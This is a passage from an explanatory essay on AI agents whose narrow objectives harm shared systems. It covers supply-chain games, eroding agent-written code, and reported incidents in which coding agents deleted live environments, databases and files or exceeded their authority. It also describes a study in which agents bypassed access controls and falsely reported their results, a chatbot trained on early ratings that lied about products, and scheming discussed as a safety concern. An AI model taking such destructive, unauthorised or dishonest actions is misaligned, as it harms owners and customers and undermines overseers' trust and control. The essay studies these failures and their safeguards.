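|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

These figures come from small games in which the software enforced payments automatically. Agents owned by different companies would need someone to detect violations and collect the money.

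*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a team of agents that share a fixed daily budget for an online service. An agent told to respect the shared budget loses out to agents without that instruction, so the framework suggests monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated violations.

A quota would be simple to apply to the energy reserve. At ρ = 1.2, a limit of about 2.2 kWh per household each night would keep total draws just below the peak yield, even after some wear. Each household would have to cut its use by roughly half a kWh, and the limit would work no matter how impatient the agents were. The operator would need to know how fast the reserve regrows and would have to lower the limit if regrowth slowed.

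## A supply chain in which each agent cuts its own costs

Unlike the households in the energy experiment, which shared one reserve, firms in a supply chain form a line, and each firm's orders can pass its problems on to the next. Management researchers have studied this since the 1960s using a classroom simulation called the Beer Distribution Game, which language models now play too. In one experiment, a model that reasoned better than its neighbours lowered its own costs but raised those of the whole chain.

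### How a small rise in demand grows

A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer supply beer to customers. In each period, the first three decide how much to order from the stage above, and the manufacturer decides how much to brew. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has language models play a version in which an order takes two periods to reach the supplier, the beer takes two more to arrive, and brewing takes three. Each unit in stock costs a player 0.5 per period, and each unit it owes its customer costs 1. Players normally see only their own stock, their deliveries and the orders they receive, so only the retailer knows what customers buy.

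Suppose customers have long bought 4 units of beer a week. Each stage keeps enough beer, in its storeroom and on the way, to cover two weeks of orders at the latest rate. Customers then permanently start buying 5 units a week.

1. The retailer replaces the 5 units it sold. It also raises its two-week cover from 8 units to 10, so it orders 7.
2. The wholesaler assumes that orders of 7 will continue. It replaces 7, raises its cover from 8 to 14 and orders 13.
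3. The distributor replaces 13, raises its cover from 8 to 26 and orders 31.
4. The manufacturer replaces 31, raises its cover from 8 to 62 and brews 85.

| | Usual order | First order after the rise | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Wholesaler | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Distributor | 4 | 31 | 0 |
| Manufacturer | 4 | 85 | 0 |

Each stage triples the increase it sees, so 1 extra unit becomes 81. This growth is called the bullwhip effect. The manufacturer then brews nothing for fourteen weeks. A stage that covers L weeks multiplies the increase by 1 + L, so longer delivery times make the problem worse.

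Players often do worse than the example because they forget the beer already on its way and order it again. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists other known causes, including placing orders in batches and responding to price changes. Rationing is another, since buyers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

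### One better reasoner among weaker ones

Jiang and colleagues ran the game for 20 periods, with customer demand equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. Their weaker models were DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and their stronger ones were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which reason at length before answering. For each model family, they tested a team of four weaker models, a team of four stronger ones, and four mixed teams, each with one stronger model at a different stage. They ran each set-up 32 times.

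Demand had no trend for the agents to detect, but orders still swung more widely further up the chain. The researchers report that order variance (the average squared distance from the mean) rose by 82.3 and 79.8 per cent for the weaker and stronger DeepSeek teams, and by 74.2 and 74.3 per cent for the GPT teams. A simple formula that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect in the same game, so the delays alone don't explain the agents' wider swings.

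When the agents shared no information, replacing only the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer with a stronger model lowered that stage's cost but raised the whole chain's cost above that of a team made up entirely of weaker models. The weaker team's cost was 751 for DeepSeek and 642 for GPT. Jiang and colleagues plot the mixed teams' costs but give no exact figures or significance test for this comparison, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

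Stronger reasoning sometimes helped. Using stronger models at all four stages brought the total down to 487 for DeepSeek and 567 for GPT, and using one only at the retailer made orders somewhat steadier. The retailer is the only stage that sees real demand, so it has better information to reason about. Stages further up see only their neighbour's orders, and Jiang and colleagues argue that a stronger model there reacts more sharply to random swings in those orders.

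The example with 5 customers' units shows why an agent that minimises its own costs has little reason to moderate its orders. Suppose the wholesaler orders 6 a week for four weeks instead of ordering 13 one week and 1 the next. The distributor's largest order falls from 31 to 10, and the manufacturer's from 85 to 22. But the wholesaler has slightly less than two weeks' cover for three weeks, and it alone bears the cost if it runs short, while most of the savings go to the distributor and manufacturer. The wholesaler's sharper changes in orders therefore impose an external cost on them.

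### What sharing information changes

In a second condition, every agent saw the stock and unfilled orders of all four stages. Orders became steadier and total costs fell in every uniform team.

| Team | Mean order variance, not shared | Mean order variance, shared | Total cost, not shared | Total cost, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.4 | 17.7 | 487 | 407 |
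| GPT-4.1 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 13.7 | 567 | 412 |

Mean variance fell by 31 to 56 per cent, but median variance fell by only 10 to 41 per cent, so preventing a few very erratic runs accounted for much of the benefit. The pattern in which one stage gained at the chain's expense also disappeared.

Sharing information works because it helps a stage tell a lasting change from a neighbour's one-off adjustment. Suppose every stage in the example could see that customers were buying 5 units and based its cover on that figure. The wholesaler would replace the 7 units it shipped, raise its cover by only 2 and order 9. The distributor would order 11 and the manufacturer would brew 13 instead of 85. From the following week, everyone would order 5. The agents have the same objectives in both versions, so nearly all of the difference comes from not knowing what customers are buying.

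The bullwhip effect is largely a failure of information under the all-the-facts test. The wholesaler reads its order book correctly but wrongly predicts that orders of 7 will last. It would order less if it knew the facts, unlike the stockpiling agent.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than the arithmetic, because the researchers changed the agents' instructions along with their information. Agents without shared data had to decide solely from their own local state, while agents with shared data were instructed to use it to make "globally optimal decisions". Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the wider objective. A cleaner test would change one thing at a time, by giving some agents the shared data but telling each to minimise only its own cost, and giving others the wider goal but letting them see only their own stage.

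Other results suggest that information is only part of the explanation. In *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025) varied how much priority agents gave to not running out of beer, with the same demand and no shared data. When agents balanced the costs of stock and shortages, the variance of the manufacturer's orders was 109 times that of customer demand. When they put avoiding shortages first, the variance was about 54,000 times that of demand. Both groups had the same kind of information, so the difference came from their aims.

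Sharing information reduced these figures to about 6 and 378. But among agents that accepted a high risk of shortages, it steadied the manufacturer's orders while making the retailer's and wholesaler's more erratic, which suggests that more information can lead some agents to overreact.

A third problem, neglect of beer on order, persisted even with shared information. An agent should react the same way whether it is one unit short in its storeroom or one unit short in its deliveries, because both shortages have the same effect on future supply. Jiang and colleagues found that agents in every set-up, including the teams of four stronger models, gave too little weight to beer on order. The agents had information about arriving deliveries but seem to have used it poorly, much as other agents ignored an accurate simulator.

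Ignorance and narrow objectives also make each other worse. A wholesaler that cannot tell whether a rise in orders will last must risk either a shortage or spare stock. If it counts only its own costs, it will tend to guard against the shortage, which costs twice as much. A wholesaler that also counted costs further up the chain would order more cautiously while it remained unsure.

### Where other studies disagree

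Long and colleagues ran 25-week games in which weekly customer demand rises from 4 to 8 units and stays there. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut total costs by 7 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, although stock data had steadied the teams studied by Jiang and colleagues. A wholesaler that sees customer demand can tell directly whether a rise is real, whereas one that sees stock levels has to work out what the other stages will do.

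In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) told agents to minimise the whole team's costs and gave some of them everyone's stock positions. Sharing this information significantly reduced order variance for only 2 of 11 models. DeepSeek-V3 was not one of the two, which conflicts with the 2026 experiment, where it clearly benefited. With GPT-4, sharing steadied the retailer's and wholesaler's orders, but the distributor's and manufacturer's orders had large spikes.

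Part of the disagreement comes from the statistics. Zhang and colleagues had only 11 teams in each condition and required significance at the 1 per cent level, a threshold that three of the four uniform teams in the 2026 experiment would also miss. The statistics cannot account for the spikes, however. None of the 11 models used extended reasoning, so they may have been unable to use the data. In any case, a team-wide objective and shared information were not enough to make these agents coordinate well.

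The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In *EnterpriseBench*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had an agent play the retailer while fixed formulas ran the other stages. With DeepSeek-V3, costs ranged from about 19,000 to 56,000 depending on how the agent organised its reasoning. Letting several copies discuss each decision worked best with DeepSeek-V3 and worst with GPT-4.1. Differences in prompts and set-up could therefore explain much of the conflict between studies.

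*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) gave agents two potentially conflicting goals, to minimise their own costs and to keep the supply chain stable. Across its 240 ten-week games, agents that acted more independently had lower costs as distributors but higher costs as retailers, with no clear effect at the other two stages. The analysis relates each agent's independence only to results at its own stage, so it cannot show whether the distributors' savings came at other agents' expense.

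Erratic behaviour can also start with the agents themselves. Long and colleagues held customer demand at 4 units every week, so agents had no change in demand to misread, but those further up the chain still ordered very different amounts from one run to the next. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts at each decision did not help, which suggests that the models lacked a sound ordering rule. A spending limit cut total costs by 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick. The limit prevents the largest panic orders without requiring firms to share data.

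These agents can do better than people. Even without added limits or shared data, supply chains run by GPT-5 mini cost 33 per cent less than those run by student teams, and chains run by Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, cost 77 per cent less. But training a separate copy of Qwen for each stage to cut that stage's own costs made the chain perform worse than it did with no training. Each copy also learned without the other stages' experience, so the local objectives may not be the only cause.

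### A hypothetical firm with a stock agent and a cash-flow agent

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents with individually rational objectives can produce poor joint results even when one organisation controls them all. The following case is hypothetical.

A firm sells 100 units a week, buying them for $10 each and selling them for $15. Its stock agent is meant to keep the shelves full, and its cash-flow agent is meant to keep the bank balance high. To save cash, the cash-flow agent approves only half of each order. The stock agent needs 100 units, so it starts asking for 200. When the requests double, the cash-flow agent approves only a quarter of each, so the stock agent asks for 400.

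Then a large customer pays early. The firm now has plenty of cash, so the cash-flow agent approves an order in full, and the firm spends $4,000 instead of $1,000. To rebuild the balance, the agent blocks new orders for four weeks. The 400 units run out just as it lifts the block, and the next delivery takes two weeks. The firm loses 200 sales and $1,000 of profit.

Neither agent has broken a rule or misread a figure, yet the stock agent ends up with the empty shelves it was trying to prevent. Its inflated orders resemble those of buyers who expect rationing. Better forecasts could make the problem worse, as with the stockpiling agent, because the stock agent could inflate its requests more precisely. The facts about sales and cash would help only if the agents had a reason to act on them for the firm's benefit.

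The owner can give the agents that reason more easily than a supply chain can, because both agents spend the same firm's money. For example, it could charge the stock agent for cash tied up in goods and the cash-flow agent for lost sales. Separate firms would first have to agree on how to measure the costs they impose on one another and who should pay.

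## Software agents that finish the task and harm the system

Coding agents write and edit programs, run commands and operate live systems. They can harm a system slowly, by making its code harder to extend, or within seconds, by deleting something that other people depend on. The slow harm makes more work for whoever has to change the program next, much as an agent in a supply chain can pass its costs on to other firms. It often comes from locally valid actions, while the sudden incidents usually also involve a false belief or something the agent had no authority to do.

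### Three patches and three delivery charges

Suppose the owner of an online shop uses a coding agent for small changes. In January the owner asks it to make the checkout add a delivery charge of $5 plus $1 per kilogram. In March the owner asks it to show the charge on invoices, and mentions that the shop now rounds weights up to the next whole kilogram. In June the owner asks for a program that refunds the delivery charge on lost parcels, and mentions that orders over $100 now have free delivery.

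Each time, the agent writes a formula in the part of the program it is working on, and the tests for that part pass.

| Part of the program | Formula | Result for a $120 order weighing 2.5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 5 + weight | $7.50 |
| Invoice | 5 + weight rounded up | $8.00 |
| Refund | nothing over $100, otherwise 5 + weight rounded up | $0 |

A customer whose parcel goes missing has paid $7.50 for delivery, has an invoice for $8 and gets no delivery refund.

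The agent completed each request. It may have known about the older formulas and left them alone, since editing them could break something and wouldn't help with the current task. One shared formula would have prevented the conflict. Suppose setting that up takes an extra 20 minutes, and each additional copy adds 15 minutes to every later change in the charge. With two additional copies, the shared formula saves 30 minutes on the next change, which is more than the time spent setting it up. An agent whose objective ends with the current request counts the 20 minutes but not the time saved later.

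### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has found evidence that real agents leave this kind of work behind. Its *Research Update* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use as they stood. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, and two were hard to read or maintain or had similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task. These estimates are rough, and METR's reviewers were not the projects' developers.

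In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The AI patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also gave them human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent of those. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

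Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. These fit the pattern of slow harm better than the patches that didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, which were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. The agents had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the quality problems, and most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

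Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* lists results for Senior SWE-bench, which requires solutions with both "correctness and taste". The four leading models, all from 2026, tied at 34.7 per cent.

### Agents that build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents extend their own programs, because a review of one patch cannot show what happens after several more. It has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. At each step, an agent in a fresh session receives the code from the previous step and a new list of required features, but never sees the tests or later requirements. In one problem, a code-search tool must handle only Python at first, then JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the whole program will have a lot to rewrite.

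The researchers measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. They gave each function f a mass:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through a function, which grows with every "if". A function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, have a combined mass of 10 × 4 × 4 = 160. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 160/320 = 0.5.

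Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs across the 15 models. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the model wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. No model passed every test for any of the problems. GPT-5.5 did best, fully passing 14.8 per cent of the steps.

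Between the first and last steps, the cost per step more than doubled, and the pass rate on the most basic tests fell from 64.6 to 35.5 per cent. The agents' earlier shortcuts may have made their later work harder, in which case the behaviour would be self-defeating over a whole project, or the later steps may be harder in themselves. The benchmark always has agents build on their own code, so it doesn't show how they would perform the later steps from a clean start.

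Human code also gets worse, but less often. Orlanski and colleagues examined 473 open-source Python projects and found that erosion had risen in 53 per cent of them. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. It also grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, though this comparison may be unfair because each benchmark step adds a whole set of features, while a human developer's change can be a few lines.

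More recent results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard show only modest progress. In the table, verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful.

| Model and reasoning effort | Steps fully passed | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
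| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |

Both newer models wrote cleaner code at higher effort, but they cost three to four times as much to run, and only GPT-6 Astra passed more steps. An owner who judged the agents by tests passed per dollar would choose medium effort and get the more eroded code.

Ignorance could explain some of the erosion, because an agent has less reason to prepare for a JavaScript requirement it doesn't know about. But an experiment with prompts suggests that the objective matters too. The standard prompt told agents little more than to solve the problem. Adding a list of bad habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, so the agent could write cleaner code without knowing any more about future requirements.

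The better prompt lowered the share of steps that GPT-5.5 fully passed from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, and it raised costs. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from step to step. One exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

Sudden harm often begins when an agent removes something that is blocking its task. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter.

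Amazon disputes that AI was at fault. It attributes the interruption to user error in configuring access controls, and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also says the problem affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. According to The Stack, an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

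Amazon also disputes that AWS had more than one outage, saying a second incident in the report took place outside AWS. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone later removed the reference. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

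Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true. The access settings explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair an unused environment. If Kiro knew that people were using this one and gave no weight to the interruption, its objective was too narrow. If it assumed that the environment was unused, or that rebuilding would take a few minutes, it had a false belief. The public accounts don't show which happened.

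It is also unclear whether Kiro had permission, because the role allowed the deletion but apparently nobody had meant it to. Of the incidents in this section, this one comes closest to a locally valid action, though there is too little evidence to be sure.

### Deletions based on a false belief

The loss of a database at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, is better documented. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with one command to its hosting provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Euronews (2026) reports that the agent had been doing a routine task and that the deletion took nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered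 the data.

The agent had run into a mismatch in login credentials. On the developer's machine, it found an access token, a stored key that lets software act on an account, and used it to delete a storage volume. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version of the system and hadn't checked. It added that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution, Futurism reports.

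By this account, the agent acted on a false belief and exceeded its authority, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its action was therefore not locally valid. But a language model's explanation of its own behaviour may be only a plausible story, so it is weak evidence of the cause. A narrow objective may also have contributed, because checking which system the volume belonged to would have delayed the task briefly, while a wrong guess harmed PocketOS and its customers.

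An incident in September 2026 had more to do with false belief. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that a developer had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well. In the eleventh, the agent was clearing out a test copy that contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the originals. It didn't recognise them as pointers, so it followed them and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. Then it told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something.

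The clean-up would have been correct if the folders had been ordinary ones. An agent that knew they were pointers would presumably have left their contents alone, so the all-the-facts test suggests that the agent acted out of ignorance. A fix should start with how the agent checks folders before deleting them, though a backup would also have limited the loss.

### An agent that disabled its own email

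An agent can also cause disproportionate damage while trying to satisfy one person's request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes a February 2026 study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a set of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock, had their own email accounts, files and memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines.

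One of the researchers, who did not own the agent Ash, asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash looked for alternatives and proposed resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. The researcher approved this twice. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, but did not reliably check that the secret was gone.

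Ash knew the reset was drastic but gave great weight to one person's request and little to its owner, who lost a working email assistant. The reset was also partly self-defeating, because Ash could no longer do its own email work. It wasn't locally valid either, since someone other than the owner had approved it. Ash may also have been wrong to believe that the reset would remove the secret.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible and did not estimate how common they are. They also gave the agents unusually broad access, against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents.

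### Unsafe behaviour after ordinary errors

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks and introduced errors, such as a missing file, a web page that returned a "not found" error, or a website that temporarily refused further requests. They didn't try to trick the agents. Of 2,000 runs with such errors, 64.9 per cent included at least one action that the researchers' grading system rated medium or high risk. In half of these cases, the agents didn't tell the user about the unsafe behaviour.

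The agents' actions included searching unrelated files, contacting strangers, getting around access controls and making false claims about the result. In a trial run before the main study, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected every text file from the researcher's public code projects. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including dangerous requests. The AI provider's automated checks then blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached university administrators and campus security.

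In most of these cases the agent had detected that the file or page was missing. It kept looking for a way to finish the task and gave little weight to the people its search might affect, so its behaviour seems more likely to come from its objective than from a factual error. Many of the actions also went beyond what the user had authorised, and the false reports were dishonest, so neither was locally valid. Other cases are less clear, such as when an agent with access to a whole computer searches every folder for a missing file. It has technical permission to do so, but its user may not expect it to.

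The software around a model greatly affected the results. When a web page was missing, GPT-5 searched the web well beyond the task in 83 of 120 runs with one agent system and in none with another. But the second system weakened the security of its connections in 37 runs. Letting the model reason for longer did not make unsafe behaviour less frequent.

These rates come from tasks that the researchers deliberately obstructed, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in normal use. A language model did much of the classification, and people reviewed the categories. Most runs used OpenAI models, though Gemini, Grok and Claude models showed the same kinds of behaviour.

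### Permissions, backups and review

Many engineers would say that poor access control caused the sudden incidents, and that the remedy is the same set of restrictions they have always used for careless people and faulty scripts. Crane himself blamed "systemic failures" that made the PocketOS deletion "not only possible but inevitable". Railway's explanation partly supports this view. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the token gave access to the whole account, although narrower tokens were available. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's website, but this protection did not cover delete commands sent directly by a program. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to those commands. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

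An undo period can reduce the harm an agent does without broadening its objective. Suppose deleting and rebuilding part of a system saves an agent half an hour, with a 1 per cent chance of destroying data that would take 1,000 hours to replace. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 hours, so the deletion is a bad choice for the owner. If the owner can restore the data with only five hours of disruption, the expected loss falls to three minutes and the same choice is reasonable.

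Such safeguards also work whatever the cause. A 48-hour delay would protect data from an agent with a false belief, an agent with a narrow objective or a tired engineer. This is a strong reason to put them in place first, especially since investigators often can't establish why an agent acted as it did.

Access settings may not be the whole cause. Abdelwahab also says that agents' actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for than people's actions are. An agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, while a person tends to stop and ask for help. The experiments with ordinary errors fit this description. They also show why it matters for permissions, because an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle will look for another way to proceed. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed the protections on Railway's website by sending its command another way, with no apparent attempt to evade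 them. Some actions, such as emailing a stranger, can't be undone.

Permissions are even less effective against slow harm. The agent that wrote three delivery formulas needed access to all three parts of the program, and a backup would restore the same conflicting code. Review can catch the problem, but if each patch needs 26 minutes of repair, as METR estimated for its small sample, twenty patches a day would take one person more than eight hours. Owners who use agents to save developers' time will be tempted to skip this work.

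Automatic checks take less work than human review. A project could reject any patch that adds a second copy of a formula or pushes a function's complexity above 10, so the agent would have to avoid some later maintenance problems to complete its current task. However, an agent could meet the complexity limit by splitting a long function into arbitrary pieces, which would make the code no easier to change. Someone who knows the program would still have to read the code from time to time.

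## How training makes objectives local, and ways to widen them

Reviews, backups and spending limits restrain an agent but don't change what it pursues. Its objective comes largely from training, where developers can unintentionally narrow it. They may give later rewards too little weight, collect ratings before an action's consequences appear, or leave effects on other people out of the reward.

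### How training narrows an objective

Suppose an agent runs a water pump and can skip maintenance that would reduce its reward by 2. If it skips the maintenance, the pump breaks down ten steps later, which reduces its reward by 10. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, the agent values that later loss at 10 × 0.8¹⁰ = 1.07 and skips the maintenance. With γ = 0.9, it values the loss at 3.49 and does the maintenance. Its choice changes at about γ = 0.85. Developers may choose a lower γ because distant rewards depend on many later actions and on luck, which makes learning from them slow.

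Training also usually takes place in episodes, which are runs of limited length. If an episode lasts eight steps, the breakdown never happens during training, and the agent learns to skip the service even with γ = 1. The discount factor also determined whether Tran and Yu's pricing agents kept prices high or competed when trained against an undercutting rival.

Developers train many language models on people's ratings. Raters compare two answers, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Someone who rates a piece of advice a minute after reading it cannot know how it turned out, so the training accounts for later consequences only as well as the rater can predict them.

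A reward can also omit something that matters. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) describes an agent whose training rewarded concise work on every type of task. The agent learned to search too little on questions that needed several tool calls in a row. The timing of its anticipatory actions also drifted, because the reward did not depend on it. The paper's general rule is that "whatever the signal omits, optimization trades away". Its remedy was to reward thoroughness on the multi-step questions and brevity only where it did no harm.

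A reward can omit harm to people. Suppose a delivery agent can save 10 cents by driving past a school, where the noise and danger do $5 of harm to the people there. A reward based on delivery costs favours that route by 10 cents, and further training makes the agent better at finding such savings. Raising the discount factor γ or adding later ratings from the delivery company wouldn't help, because the reward would still omit the harm to people at the school.

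### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping chatbot to test the effect of early ratings. A simulated customer needed a feature such as 8K resolution in a television, and only the chatbot could see which of three products had it. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a suitable television for $500 when another suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

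Another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot. Training on ratings given right after the conversation raised satisfaction but pushed the customer's real score below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did.

Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome before collecting the rating. Suppose a false claim earns 4 out of 5 at first but 1 after the television arrives, while the truth earns 3 both times. The truth then scores higher only if the rating comes after the outcome. Even with an imperfect simulator, the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, because the simulator works out what the customer receives without relying on the chatbot's claims.

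In a study with 200 people, each participant used one of two chatbots based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024.

| Result | Trained on early ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

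People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so early ratings could not have revealed the difference.

A fact check would catch the chatbot's false claims, which were wrong even when judged on their own. But early ratings can also reward honest advice that pleases now and disappoints later, such as recommending a cheap printer without considering the price of its ink. To account for this, the method needs a simulation that runs long enough to include the disappointment. Liang and colleagues simulated a single purchase and acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes would need something more elaborate. Their ratings also came only from the customer, so they would still not reflect harm to anyone else.

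### Greedy choices and gambling tasks

Language models can be short-sighted on tasks they haven't been trained to do. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a set of buttons with different, unknown average payoffs. Each model had 50 presses to earn as much as it could.

Doing well requires some presses that look wasteful at the time. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 5, and an untried button always gives either 0 or 6, with equal odds. The untried button gives 3 on average, so it is a bad choice for the last press. With 50 presses left, however, trying it once and then keeping the better button earns 3 + 49 × 5.5 = 272.5 on average, compared with 250 for never trying it. Trying it is worthwhile whenever more than five presses remain.

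With ten buttons, the two larger models tried only 65 per cent of them on average. With twenty buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. They settled on the best button they had found and rarely tried new ones after about ten presses.

Schmied and colleagues also asked the largest model to calculate a standard score that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and then to act on it. The model identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, so ignorance of the better action cannot explain those choices.

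Training on the game's rewards increased the share of buttons that the smallest model tried by 12 per cent, and a bonus point for trying each new button raised coverage from 50 to 70 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore make an agent less short-sighted if the reward covers the benefits of exploring. These were small to medium-sized models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

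Other evidence counts against a general claim that language models are short-sighted. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five models with 120 people on the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test with four decks of cards. Two decks pay more per card but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. For example, a deck that pays 10 per card but takes back 125 once in ten cards loses 2.5 per card on average, while one that pays 5 and takes back 25 just as often gains 2.5.

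Over 80 rounds, all five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, chose the better decks more often than people did. Li and colleagues had changed the wording and payoffs to make it harder for the models to rely on memorised descriptions of the test. But the models had the advantage of a written record of every earlier choice and result, while people saw the latest score and a running total.

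The two experiments test different abilities. In the gambling task, penalties appear during play, so an agent can avoid bad decks by averaging past results. Li and colleagues compared the models with several near-optimal strategies, one of which does little more than average past results and occasionally choose at random. The button game requires an agent to give up a known reward for information it doesn't yet have. Neither task resembles the shared energy reserve, where the shortage came after many nights of normal supply and the agents had no record of earlier rounds. The gambling results show that models can learn from feedback to prefer long-run gains, but not that they will anticipate a loss they have never experienced.

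### The safety case for short horizons

Some AI safety researchers see a short horizon as protection against scheming, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Suppose an agent could give up 1 now to gain 100 after 200 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it values the later gain at 13.4 and has a reason to make the trade. With γ = 0.95, it values the gain at less than 0.004, which is too little to justify giving up 1.

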